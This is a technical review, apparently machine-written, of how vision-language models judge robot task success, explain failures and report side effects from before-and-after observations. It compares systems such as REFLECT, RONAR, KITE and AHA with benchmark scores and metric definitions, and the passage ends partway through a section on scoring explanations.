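# Vision-language models that explain robot task outcomes from before-and-after observations

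## What an account of a robot's task should contain

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Robotics researchers give such a model a record from before, during and after a robot's task, usually photographs, and ask whether the robot did what it was told and, if not, why. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of 2,197 recorded robot attempts, lists how people use the answers: to reward a robot during training, filter its training data, rank control programs, or decide whether the robot should try again.

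Someone who comes home to a kitchen where a robot has been working will also want to know what else the robot changed. It may have put the mug in the sink but broken a glass on the way. Whether a VLM can report the broken glass, and not only confirm that the mug is in the sink, depends partly on which observations it receives.

### What the model receives

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia et al., 2025) describes a typical VLM design. A visual encoder turns each image into numerical vectors, and a tokenizer prepares the words of the question in the same way. A language model then processes the two together and writes the answer, but it cannot recover image detail that the encoder lost.

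The simplest input is two photographs. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) gives a prompt with one image of the scene before the robot acts and one from afterwards. The model must output YES if the robot completed the operation, or NO with a brief reason. Pacaud and colleagues also compare before with after, but they use several cameras at each moment, so an object hidden behind the arm in one view may be visible in another.

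Many systems add key frames, which are selected moments from the run. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024), for instance, arranges them in a single grid, with key frames along one axis and camera views along the other. *KITE* (2026) scores each frame by optical flow, a measure of how much the picture moves from one frame to the next. It favours the frames with the most movement and adds evenly spaced ones to make up the number. This method suits a fumbled grasp better than a dripping tap, because a drip moves hardly any of the picture. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) gives a verdict-only judge ten frames plus the final frames from any extra cameras. Navasardyan and colleagues send the whole clip to models that accept video and 32 evenly spaced frames to the others, though two of their fourteen sources contain only a start frame and an end frame.

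Sound and robot state (joint positions, whether the gripper is open) can resolve questions about a task's outcome that camera images cannot. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used both, because a falling object or a running tap is often easier to hear than to see. FailBench leaves out such signals, although four of its sources recorded force or sound, so its scores don't measure how much a microphone would help.

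### Verdict, explanation, list

A success verdict is a yes-or-no answer to whether the robot achieved the requested task. A failure explanation describes what went wrong and what caused it. A list of side effects records changes the robot caused that the task did not call for, whether or not the task succeeded.

Navasardyan and colleagues list what researchers now request beyond a verdict on whether the task succeeded: explanations, failure categories, corrective actions, progress signals, and graded scores. They point out that each of these contains the verdict. Their list omits side effects, which a model could report without knowing the verdict. To report a broken glass as a side effect, for example, a model would need to know that the task was to move a mug to the sink, but not whether the mug got there.

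Failure explanations do not cover the side effects of successful runs. In both the two-image prompt above and AHA's formulation, the model gives a reason only when its answer is "no", so if the robot completes its task but breaks a glass, the model is not prompted to mention the glass.

Explanations also have to distinguish execution failures from planning failures. In an execution failure, a sound action does not produce its intended result, as when the gripper drops the mug halfway. In a planning failure, the plan would not achieve the task even if every step worked, as when it sends a bowl to the sink instead of the mug. Pacaud and colleagues define the planning check as a function of the first image, the task and the proposed plan, and the execution check as a function of the images before and after, the task and a single step of the plan. Each returns 0 or 1. Because the planning check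 doesn't use an image of the result, it can at most predict side effects. FailBench covers only execution failures and criticizes published scores for usually pooling the two kinds, which averages a nearly solved problem with an unsolved one.

A side effect fits under neither heading. A sound plan in which every step works can still leave a glass on its side.

### The outputs as sets

Let E be the set of changes the task calls for, the expected changes, and let O be the set of changes observed between the start of the task and its end. Then:

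- Unmet goals = E − O, the changes that should have happened and did not.
- Side effects = the robot-caused part of O − E, the changes that happened without being part of the task.

E is the set of expected changes, and O is the set of observed changes. The verdict is "success" when E − O is empty. Otherwise, the explanation of the failure must cover every change in E − O. The side effects are the changes in O − E. A model can get one of these differences right while ignoring the other.

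Suppose a kitchen robot is told to put a mug in the sink. It does, but it also tips over a glass, leaves a drawer open, pushes a sponge aside and leaves the tap dripping. The robot reports only that the mug is in the sink, that the drawer is open and, incorrectly, that a plate has moved.

| Change (invented example) | In E | In O | In the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the sink | yes | yes | yes |
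| Glass tipped over | no | yes | no |
| Drawer left open | no | yes | yes |
| Sponge pushed aside | no | yes | no |
| Tap left dripping | no | yes | no |
| Plate moved | no | no | yes |

E − O is empty, so the task succeeded and the report's verdict is correct. O − E has four members, all caused by the robot. Let S be the set of real side effects and L the set the report lists. Side-effect recall is the share of real side effects that the report mentions, |L ∩ S| / |S|, which is 1/4 here. Side-effect precision is the share of reported side effects that are real, |L ∩ S| / |L|, which is 1/2 here because, of the drawer and the plate, only the drawer is a real side effect. Both numbers are necessary, because a report that listed every object in the kitchen as disturbed would have perfect recall but be useless. A bare verdict lists no side effects, so its recall here is zero and its precision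 is undefined.

Verdicts need a separate measure because test sets are often unbalanced. Suppose that 90 of 100 runs succeeded (again, invented numbers). A model that always answers "success" is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, is only (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50, the same as guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason. Their best model scores 0.77, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

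A yes-or-no score can also be mistaken for a measure of how well a model identifies side effects. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a VLM by giving it eight frames from each of 256 runs and asking whether the robot had touched anything other than its target. The model flagged 60 of the 108 runs that contained such a contact and wrongly flagged 6 of the 148 clean ones, for 55.6% recall and 90.9% precision. Both figures are calculated per run, so in the mug kitchen the same judge's "yes" would count as correct even if it had noticed only the drawer, or had wrongly thought that the plate moved. Recall per side effect is probably lower than 55.6%, since a run can contain several contacts and the judge has to notice only one.

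What counts as a change is partly a convention. *CriticHack* (2026) uses a 20-millimetre threshold to separate clean successes on a drawer task from successes that also open the wrong drawer. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, a study of models that control household robots, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) record a violation when an object that merely supports the task falls or shifts by more than 10 centimetres, but not for contact alone. Deng and colleagues tell their judge to count any touch that displaces something, however gentle. A sponge nudged five centimetres would be a side effect under Deng and colleagues' rule but not under the 10-centimetre one, so recall figures from different studies may not be comparable even where they exist.

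### Which changes are the robot's

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate side effects with a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and if the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalise breaking vases, but there are also electrical sockets and walls, and listing every possible disruption in advance may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. They link this to the frame problem, an old problem in knowledge representation about how to specify efficiently everything an action leaves unchanged.

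*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the worry into a small test in a grid environment modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and notes that they can occur even when the system pursues a legitimate objective. This definition is narrower than the one above because it covers only undesired effects. The wider definition seems safer for a report after the fact, because the kitchen's owner can decide whether the sponge matters only if the report lists it.

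Amodei and colleagues also explain why the words "robot-caused" are needed. A naive penalty on side effects, which penalises any difference between the present state and the initial one, would make a robot resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other people. They suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still, although standing still is hardly neutral for a robot holding a heavy box.

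A report has the same problem. Suppose a housemate moved the kettle while the robot was handling the mug. The kettle is in O − E, and listing it as one of the robot's side effects lowers the report's precision from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. Excluding it properly requires a third picture, of the kitchen as it would have looked without the robot, which a simulator can produce but a camera in a real kitchen cannot.

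### What two images leave out

Some events, such as the arm knocking a bottle that wobbles and settles back in place, leave no trace in the final frame. Deng and colleagues' prompt accounts for this. The model first compares the opening and closing frames to check whether each object other than the target has shifted, turned or fallen. It then checks the middle frames for brief contacts, which count even if the object ends up back in place. This second step isn't possible with only two images.

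Other changes are hard or impossible to see in the images. A second camera might show that a glass has rolled behind the toaster, but no camera outside a closed cupboard will show that a plate has cracked inside it. A dripping tap looks much like a closed one in a still photograph.

The two photographs also leave out causes and timing. The second shows a glass on its side, but not whether the robot's elbow or the cat knocked it over, or whether it fell while the arm was reaching for the mug or on the way back. Anyone who wants to correct the robot needs to know which movement caused the fall.

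The nearest measurement of how much the missing frames matter comes from robot control, so it bears only indirectly on explanation. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash direct a simulated robot through 16 tasks that depend on earlier events, such as where an object went out of sight. The robot succeeded in 51.9% of runs when the model received the full video so far, and in 30.3% when it received only the first and current frames. Success fell from 71.5% to 17.5% in one group of tasks but only from 62.0% to 54.5% in another. Raising Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning effort from low to high did not make up for the missing frames, and its success rate with two frames stayed at about 33%. These tasks were designed to test memory, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for an ordinary tidying job.

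Scoring can have the same blind spots. If graders see only the same two photographs as the model, they will leave the dripping tap out of O. In the mug example, that leaves three side effects and raises recall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 3, even though the model's report is unchanged. The reference list has to come from a better source than the model's input, such as a simulator's internal state or a person who walks round the room.

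### One object or the whole scene

To judge the mug task, a model has to find the mug and the sink. The rest of the picture is mostly distraction, and an experiment by Navasardyan and colleagues supports this. A first pass of Gemini 3 Flash received four frames and the task sentence, and drew a rectangle around the region needed to judge the outcome. A second pass judged the attempt from that crop alone, or from the full frames for moving cameras. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, with a gain of 10.7 points on one simulated source.

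Cropping the images produces a modest gain, but it would leave a list of side effects badly incomplete. In the mug kitchen, the crop would keep only the area around the sink. That might include the tap, but it would exclude the drawer and probably the glass, so the model would never receive the evidence of what happened to them.

Ordinary success scoring is similarly narrow. Rasouli and colleagues examined BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household chores that scores only the final states of the target objects. In one run, the robot met four of six goals for a packed lunch but dropped a chopping board on the floor. The benchmark gave the run 0.67, the same score it would have given if the board had stayed on the counter. When the researchers added goals for two supporting objects, the board and the lunch box, the score fell to 0.625. Training a VLM to reproduce the original scores would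 not reward it for tracking the board.

Listing side effects means checking every object in the room, because nobody can say beforehand which one will matter. *VoLo* (2026) handles part of this by hand, giving each task both success checks and invariant checks, which are conditions that must stay true throughout. This separates expected changes from everything else, but "everything else" includes only what somebody thought to write down. Amodei and colleagues saw the same limit in writing a separate penalty for each object, such as a vase. A VLM could in principle do without the written conditions. Deng and colleagues tried something close to that by telling their judge to note the position and orientation of every visible object before comparing frames, but it missed the contact in 48 of 108 runs.

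## Staged failures explained from written summaries of the run

REFLECT, by Liu and colleagues, explains robot failures in two steps. Perception software turns the robot's sensor readings into sentences, then GPT-4 uses only those sentences, without any images, to explain what went wrong. Because GPT-4 is used only as a language model, REFLECT is not strictly a VLM, but later systems that do use VLMs borrowed much of its design. Splitting the work this way lets anyone read exactly what information GPT-4 received, but if the perception software leaves a change out of the text, GPT-4 can only guess at it.

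### From camera frames to a scene graph

The robot's camera records depth as well as colour. At each timestep, REFLECT runs an object detector on the colour image, marks which pixels belong to which object, and uses the depth values to place those pixels in space. The result is a cloud of 3D points, each labelled with an object's name. REFLECT then uses the cloud to build a scene graph, a network whose nodes are objects and whose edges are the spatial relations between them. The robot is also a node, with a special relation for whatever its gripper holds.

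Geometric rules determine the edges. An object counts as inside another if the two are less than 5 centimetres apart and more than half of its points fall within the other's outline. Objects between 5 and 40 centimetres apart get directions such as "above" or "on the left". Objects more than 40 centimetres apart have no relation.

For objects that can change state, REFLECT also crops the picture to the object and compares the crop with a preset list of labels, such as "open" and "closed" for a fridge. It does this with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space, where the vectors for a picture and a phrase that fits it point in similar directions. REFLECT measures the fit by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

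Sound goes through almost the same procedure. The software discards stretches below a volume threshold and compares each remaining clip s with a list L of candidate labels:

l* = the label l in L with the highest cos(f₁(s), f₂(l))

Here f₁ turns the clip into a vector and f₂ does the same for the label. The rule always returns a label, even when no label on the list fits the noise.

A full scene graph for every frame would make a very long text, so REFLECT keeps only the objects that appear in the robot's plan and those with a spatial relation to one of them.

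### Three levels of summary and a dropped pot

The lowest level of the summary contains the scene graphs and sound labels for all frames. The middle level contains written captions for key frames only. A frame is a key frame if its scene graph differs from the previous frame's, if a sound starts or stops, or if the robot finishes a subgoal (a step of its plan, such as "put pot in sink"). The top level contains only the frames at the ends of subgoals.

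Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a simulated robot that has to boil water. It fills a pot at the sink, picks it up and drops it on the way to the stove. The captions for the relevant stretch contain the following, in shortened form:

| Time | Action | Recorded in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| 00:31 | Turn off the tap | Pot filled with water, gripper empty |
| 00:34 | Pick up the pot | Pot filled with water, in the gripper |
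| 00:36 | Move to the fourth burner | Pot empty, on a countertop; gripper empty; sound of something dropping |
| 00:42 | Move to the fourth burner | Four burners, all off; gripper empty |
| 00:44 | Put the pot on the fourth burner | Four burners, all off; gripper empty |

REFLECT first checks the subgoals in order. For each one, GPT-4 receives the caption from the end of that step and answers yes or no to whether the robot achieved the subgoal. Every answer is yes until 00:44, when the caption lists four burners and no pot. A "no" starts the execution analysis, in which GPT-4 receives all the key-frame captions up to that moment and is told to explain the failure in one or two sentences. Its explanation is that the robot tried to put down a pot it was no longer holding, because it had dropped the pot, full of water, at 00:36.

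This is a very good explanation of the failure because it traces an error at 00:44 to an event eight seconds earlier, but it describes the kitchen poorly. The pot goes from filled to empty within two seconds, so in a real room there would be water on the counter and probably on the floor. Neither the captions nor the answer mention a spill. Someone debugging the robot would hardly need that detail, but the kitchen's owner would have to infer from "pot filled with water" that there is water to clean up.

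If every subgoal passes but the task still fails, REFLECT moves to planning analysis. It gives GPT-4 the plan, the goal and a description of the final scene, tells it that every action worked, and asks it to find the flaw in the plan. In another version of the boiling task, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and switched on the second. In the terms used for the mug kitchen, one change is missing (the fourth burner is off) and one is a side effect (an empty burner is hot). GPT-4 reported both, because both were part of the reason the water didn't boil.

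### 130 failures made on purpose

To test the framework, Liu and colleagues built RoboFail, a dataset in which every run fails. They injected ten failures into each of ten tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. They also collected 30 real-world failures across 11 tasks, in which a person remotely controlled a robot arm in a toy kitchen to imitate a robot failing while following a plan.

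Three people compared each of GPT-4's explanations with the reference explanation in the dataset and decided by majority vote whether it was correct. The table gives the percentage judged correct for the full system and for versions with a part removed or replaced.

| Version | Simulated, execution | Simulated, planning | Real, execution | Real, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 88.4 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
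| No sound | not reported | not reported | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| No subgoal check first | 46.5 | 61.4 | 43.8 | 71.4 |
| Subgoal captions only | 76.7 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 71.4 |
| Summary written by a language model | 55.8 | 57.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 |
| BLIP2 captions | not reported | not reported | 6.3 | 35.7 |

The simulator supplied the true identity and state of every object, so the simulated scores measure how well GPT-4 reasons from a correct record. The real scores also include the errors of the object detector, CLIP and the sound model, and Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the real robot to such errors.

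The real-world test is also small. The percentages are consistent with 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures, so a single run moves the execution score by more than six points. Without sound, 8 of the 16 execution failures were explained correctly, down from 11. That is weak evidence by itself, but there is good reason to expect the effect, and another study supports it. *FINO-Net* (Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2020) trained a failure detector on 229 recordings of a real robot and found that adding depth and audio to colour images improved detection significantly.

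The subgoal check has firmer support. Without it, GPT-4 gets the whole summary and is asked directly for an explanation, and the simulated execution score falls from what must be 38 of 43 runs to 20. In one run, the robot was supposed to fetch an egg from the fridge. Without the check, GPT-4 reported that there was no egg in the gripper when the robot reached the pan. With it, the analysis began at the failed "pick up egg" step and identified the closed fridge as the cause. The version in which a language model condensed the sensor record omitted the closed fridge. Like most side effects, a closed fridge looks unimportant to a reader who doesn't know that the egg is inside.

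BLIP2, a general image-captioning model, did worst by far. It captioned one frame "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen," while REFLECT's text for the same frame recorded an open fridge and an apple in a white bowl. REFLECT's narrow text did better because its builders had decided beforehand which facts a failure explanation would need.

The step that matches crops to state labels is probably the weakest part of the real system. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open-source models, some trained, like CLIP, to match images with text. The models recognised objects reliably but consistently failed to distinguish physical states, such as a whole apple from a sliced one. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai and Kurita, 2025) required models to name an object's state, find the matching image and identify the change between two images,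 all for the same case. Most open-weight models scored at chance level. REFLECT's task is easier, because the object is already identified and there are often only two labels to choose from. Still, labelling a closed object "open" would be enough to lead GPT-4 to the wrong cause.

Later work has reused RoboFail. *ThinkAct* (2025) turned its written annotations into 300 multiple-choice questions, and FailBench includes the 30 real runs. But since RoboFail contains no successes, Navasardyan and colleagues can report only how many of the failures a model catches, and they leave the runs out of their balanced-accuracy averages. The original results have the same limitation, because a system that reported a failure in every run would lose no marks for doing so. The graders also had no reason to deduct marks for an unmentioned puddle, because they compared each answer with an explanation of the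 failure.

### Which side effects would reach the text

In the mug kitchen example, with its four side effects, the robot's plan mentions only the mug and the sink. Nobody has run REFLECT on this invented scene, but the method's published rules are explicit enough to work out what would happen.

| Side effect | Is the object in the text? | Is the change in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Glass tipped over | Only if it stands within 40 cm of the mug or the sink | Unlikely, as no label exists for an object on its side |
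| Drawer left open | Only if it is within 40 cm of the mug or the sink | Yes if so, since drawers have the labels "open" and "closed" |
| Sponge pushed aside | Probably, if it lies by the sink | Only if its relation to the mug or the sink changes |
| Tap left dripping | Probably, as taps are next to sinks | Unlikely from the image; possible from sound |

REFLECT computes where each object is, but its captions give the relations between objects and not their positions. If a sponge slides ten centimetres to the left and is still "on the left" of the sink, the caption doesn't change. REFLECT also records no relation between two objects that are both outside the plan, so if neither a plate nor its tray is in the plan, the plate could slide off without changing any edge of the graph.

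The state labels also limit what the summary can report. In simulation, the possible labels for a mug, and for some plates and bowls, include "broken". In the real kitchen, a mug can only be "filled with coffee" or "empty", and no object has a label for damage, so a cracked mug would enter the text as empty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the preset list as a limitation and suggest that a language model could propose possible states for each kind of object. This would help with the mug but not with the glass across the room, which the task filter removes before any label is applied.

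The paper also states that its framework assumes the rest of the environment stays still while the robot works. Under this assumption, when an object disappears from view, the software deletes it from the 3D map only if the robot was interacting with it. Everything else stays where the camera last recorded it. This is sensible for a cupboard that the robot has turned away from. But if the robot's elbow knocks a glass behind the toaster, the map still shows the glass on the counter. Planning analysis takes its description of the final scene from that map, so it would describe the glass as if it had never moved.

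Sound can get around some of this because it isn't filtered by task, so a microphone picks up a glass breaking on the far side of the room. But sound doesn't identify the object. The project page of Liu and colleagues shows a real run in which the robot fails to get a pot of water onto the stove. The explanation attributes the failure to something that fell at 02:43, "which might have been the pot or its contents". A report that something fell at 02:43 would still be useful to the kitchen's owner, who could go and look. However, a sliding sponge makes no noise, and a slow drip may stay below the volume threshold.

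Even when the written summary records a change, GPT-4 also has to be asked about it. The subgoal check covers only the subgoal, so if every subgoal passes and the task succeeds, no prompt asks about anything else. The planning prompt assumes that the task failed, so using it on a successful run could lead GPT-4 to invent a fault in a good plan. On failed runs, the explanations do mention some side effects. In one real run, the robot put an apple in the fridge and left the door open, and the explanation said the plan lacked a step for closing it. In another, the robot served a pink cup instead of the blue one that held the coffee, and the explanation mentioned both the misplaced pink cup and the blue one left in the machine. The explanation includes an open door or a wrongly moved cup if whoever defined the task counted it as a failure. If the researchers had cared only about the apple, the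 open door would have been a side effect of a successful run, and GPT-4 would have had no failure to explain.

Part of the trouble is that REFLECT has no reference for how the whole scene should look. *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agents* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2025) keeps REFLECT's style of scene graph and its preset state labels, but adds a reference by comparing the current graph, before each subtask, with graphs from successful runs of the same step. One part of the similarity score divides by the number of distinct objects across both graphs, so an extra object lowers it. If four objects match perfectly and a fifth is extra, that part is at most 4/5. In one test, this kind of comparison detected a bowl in the microwave before the robot tried to put a plate in. However, the comparison covers only what is relevant to the next step, and it would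 give the same result whether the robot or a person had left the bowl there.

### RONAR: the robot's own movements as evidence

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a mobile robot in a real home. Its system, RONAR, produces a running narration from three written summaries. The first covers the surroundings. The second describes how far the robot's arm is extended, which way its camera points and how fast its base is turning. The third contains the plan, the current step and the outcomes of earlier steps, which REFLECT's prompts for single subgoals leave out. A language model combines the three summaries with the narration so far to avoid repeating itself. Users can choose full technical detail, a short plain account or alerts only.

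RONAR picks key frames by keeping a running total of movement. It measures optical flow in the camera image and changes in the robot's joints and base, then rescales both so that only above-average movement adds to the total. When the total passes a threshold, the current frame becomes a key frame and the total resets. Every change of step in the plan also produces a key frame.

Wang and colleagues checked how often a key frame fell within 1.5 seconds of a real failure, which few studies of this kind do. At the threshold they used, the combined selection kept about 30 of 1,018 frames per run, and 62% of failures had a key frame that close. Changes of step alone caught 57% with about 12 frames, while neither optical flow nor joint movement alone caught more than 13%. Most of the failures caught were therefore near a change of step, which automatically produces a key frame. Lowering the threshold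 until a quarter of all frames remained raised the combined figure only to 74%. Key frames would probably miss more of the failures that happen mid-step, such as an elbow knocking over a glass when the robot is halfway across the room, although a later key frame would still show the glass if it stayed on its side.

The RONAR paper tests failure analysis on 70 runs of four chores, such as carrying a cup to the sink and heating food in a microwave. It reports 76 failures, though its breakdown by type adds up to 73. The researchers provoked some failures by rearranging rooms, but the robot operated autonomously, so the failures were less scripted than RoboFail's. With every method using GPT-4o, RONAR's explanations were about 11% more accurate than REFLECT's and 19% more accurate than those of a camera-only version of RONAR. The robot had no microphone, so REFLECT ran without audio, which makes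 the comparison fair for that robot but not for REFLECT as designed.

In one run, the robot's arm hit a chair that blocked its way while the camera was pointing elsewhere. Most participants in a user study thought the robot had failed to find the sink. RONAR's narration described the arm as slightly extended and the robot as moving fast while turning right, and it included a warning of a possible obstruction. This is some of the best evidence that a robot's own joint readings can point to a collision its cameras miss. But the narration only warned that the arm might hit something, and a side-effect report would need to establish that it hit a chair and whether the chair fell over.

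RONAR leaves out different information than REFLECT does. It filters objects by their distance from the robot, whatever the task, so a glass next to the arm stays in the text even if the plan never mentions glasses, and drops out once the robot drives far enough away. The description of the surroundings gives each object's name, distance and direction, but not its state, so a nearby drawer would be described the same way whether open or shut. The dataset has a similar gap, because the researchers marked a failure when an incident prevented the robot from completing its task. If the robot broke a vase but still delivered the cup, that rule would add nothing to the reference list, and a narration that mentioned the vase could get no credit for it.

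Twenty-four people rated RONAR's narrations 4.50 out of 5 overall and REFLECT's text 2.81. The gap is unsurprising because REFLECT's sentences were never meant for human readers. Text that a language model wrote directly from raw sensor data, without intermediate summaries, scored 4.13, which suggests that people's ratings depend a good deal on fluent prose. RONAR can also condense a whole run into a paragraph, but this requires a language model to select details again, and that kind of selection left out the closed fridge in Liu and colleagues' test.

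One alternative is to keep the raw record and summarise it only on demand. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) stores a robot's past as a tree, with sensor data at the bottom and verbal descriptions higher up. A language model starts at the top and opens the branches it needs to answer a user's question. If asked "did you knock anything over?", the model could in principle check the original images, even if no summary had mentioned a glass. It would still have to open the right branch, and a label such as "moved to sink" would not indicate that something fell there.

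### KITE: the pictures come back

By 2026 the explaining model could process images from the run directly. *KITE* gives an ordinary VLM up to eight key frames from the run, along with notes and diagrams intended to make them easier to interpret. An object detector draws labelled boxes on each frame, and a second model estimates which objects are nearer to the camera. The software uses both outputs to draw a schematic overhead map for each frame, showing a white square with one labelled circle per object. Larger circles indicate more confident detections. The VLM therefore receives up to 16 images per question. The accompanying text describes the robot, its plan and the rough layout of the scene.

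The text also includes a marker for how contact changes from one key frame to the next. The marker is "gain" if the gripper's box overlaps more with the nearest object's box and the distance between them shrinks, "loss" if the reverse happens, and "stable" otherwise. A dropped cup should produce a "loss", but a glass knocked by the robot's elbow does not, because the marker tracks only the gripper.

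None of this requires further training. The test compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from early 2025, with and without the additions on *RoboFAC* (2025), a benchmark of questions about robot failures:

| Share of correct answers | Simulated, without | Simulated, with | Real, without | Real, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run fail? | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| What kind of failure? | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
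| Where did it fail? | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The gains are large in simulation but between one and five points on real recordings, where GPT-4o detected 96% of the failures without any of the additions. The maps and notes seem to help a weak model with unfamiliar simulated images more than with photographs of real scenes, and it is unclear from this test whether a current model would benefit at all. On the real recordings, replacing the movement-based key frames with evenly spaced ones worsened results more overall than removing the maps.

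For side effects, the most important difference from REFLECT is that the VLM receives the frames themselves. If the tipped glass is in one of the eight pictures, the model might detect it even if the notes omit it. The notes omit a lot, partly because the detector keeps at most five objects per frame. In the mug kitchen, the robot's arm, the mug and the sink could take three of those places, leaving two for the glass, drawer, sponge, tap and plate. The relations do not include "inside" or "on top of", so the notes can't exactly express even the requested change, a mug in a sink. A glass appears as a circle on the overhead map whether it is standing or lying down. The paper warns that the method can miss failures that involve little motion or pass very quickly.

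In a real run with a two-armed robot, the VLM cited the overhead map as evidence that a cup had not moved. The map could also support a finding that a sponge had moved, if the sponge was among the five detections and moved far enough to show on a diagram without a scale.

RoboFAC's eight question types cover the task, the plan, the failure and the correction, so none would elicit such a finding. A model that included one in a written explanation would even score lower. *KITE* uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer in the same order and penalises words that have no match. If a model exactly reproduces a ten-word reference, it scores 1.00. If it then adds ten accurate words about a glass on its side, only half of its words match, and the score falls to 0.67.

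## Models trained on failures produced in simulation

*KITE* improved the input to an ordinary VLM. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one kind of task. Fine-tuning requires thousands of failures with correct explanations, and staging them by hand, as Liu and colleagues did for RoboFail, is slow. A simulator can produce them in bulk, and the cause of each failure is known because a program inserts the fault.

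### Seven ways to spoil a successful run

Duan and colleagues built AHA's training data from RLBench, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Each task comes with a successful scripted run, written as a list of waypoints that specify the gripper's position, its orientation and whether it should be open. A program called FailGen changes the script and runs it again. Duan and colleagues chose seven kinds of change after reviewing large collections of robot recordings and the mistakes of trained robot controllers.

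| Failure mode | What FailGen changes | What the arm then does |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | Removes the command to close the gripper | Reaches the object and moves on without it |
| Slip | Opens the gripper shortly after the grasp | Picks up the object and drops it |
| Wrong position | Shifts a waypoint by up to 0.5 m along one axis | Goes to the wrong place |
| Wrong rotation | Turns the gripper by up to half a turn about one axis | Arrives at the right place at the wrong angle |
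| Missing rotation | Blocks a turn that the task needs | Arrives without having turned |
| Wrong action sequence | Reorders the waypoints | Carries a cube to a drawer before opening the drawer |
| Wrong target object | Applies the waypoints to another object | Picks up the green cup instead of the red one |

FailGen tries every failure mode at every waypoint, because it is hard to predict which changes will make a task fail, and uses RLBench's built-in success check to find the combinations that do. The researchers wrote a description of each subtask (the stretch between two consecutive waypoints) and paired it with an explanation for each mode, so the program can assemble questions and answers automatically. A typical answer is "No, The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle". The training set has about 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks.

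If the arm misses a mug because FailGen moved a waypoint 20 centimetres to the left, the reference explanation is correct because FailGen caused the failure. If the misplaced gripper also tipped over a glass, the reference answer would describe only the offset, since all seven failure modes concern how the robot performs the requested action. If the offset were small enough for the mug to reach the sink anyway, the run would pass the success check and FailGen would not count it as a failure, even if the glass had tipped over. The wrong-object mode comes closest to covering side effects, since the robot moves an object it was not asked to move. But the label gives that movement as the reason for the failure and omits anything else the arm disturbed.

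The missing labels would have been fairly easy to produce. The simulator tracks the position of every object, and FailGen starts from a successful run of the same task. If both runs began with the same layout, comparing their final object positions would identify most of the extra changes. RLBench has no people or animals that could move the objects, so this is one of the few settings in which the comparison could establish that the robot caused a change.

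### The input grid and the trained parts

In AHA's image grid, each row is a camera and each column is a key frame, in order of time. A white patch fills the place of any missing key frame. For a mug task with three of its four key frames available, the grid would look like this:

| | Key frame 1 | Key frame 2 | Key frame 3 | Key frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Arm at rest | Gripper at the mug | Arm raised | White patch |
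| Wrist camera | Counter | Mug between the fingers | Empty fingers | White patch |
| Overhead camera | Whole counter | Arm over the mug | Mug still on the counter | White patch |

The accompanying question names the current subtask and asks for the verdict and, after a "no", the reason.

The grid gives the model several views of a possible failure, but each view has less detail. Duan and colleagues tested AHA with one, two and three cameras, and on some measures it did slightly better with one. They attribute this to the image encoder, which works at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. If the whole grid above is scaled to that size, each small picture gets about 64 by 85 pixels. A mug in the gripper might still be recognizable, but a glass on its side at the back of the counter could easily be too small to make out.

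The encoder's output passes through a projector, a small two-layer network that converts image vectors into a form the language model can process. Duan and colleagues trained the projector and the language model, Llama-2-13B, but left the encoder and the tokenizer unchanged. The training therefore changed how the model uses the visual information it receives, but couldn't make the encoder preserve more information from the images.

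The training data also included 665,000 general conversations about images and 100,000 examples of locating objects, so the failure data made up only about 6% of the total. The added data was meant to stop the model from forgetting its general abilities, and it seems to have worked. Across five standard tests of questions about images, AHA-13B (13 billion parameters) scored on average about 1.5 percentage points below a comparable model without the failure training. AHA-13B might well be able to answer "what else moved?", but the failure training contains no such question.

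### Four scores for an explanation

The binary success score is the share of "yes" or "no" answers that match the reference. Explanations are harder to score because two correct ones may share few words, so AHA's evaluation uses three measures of similarity.

ROUGE-L, the word-matching score that *KITE* also used, rests on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, not necessarily side by side. If the answer has m words, the reference has n and the shared sequence has c, then precision is c/m, recall is c/n, and the score combines them:

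ROUGE-L = 2c / (m + n)

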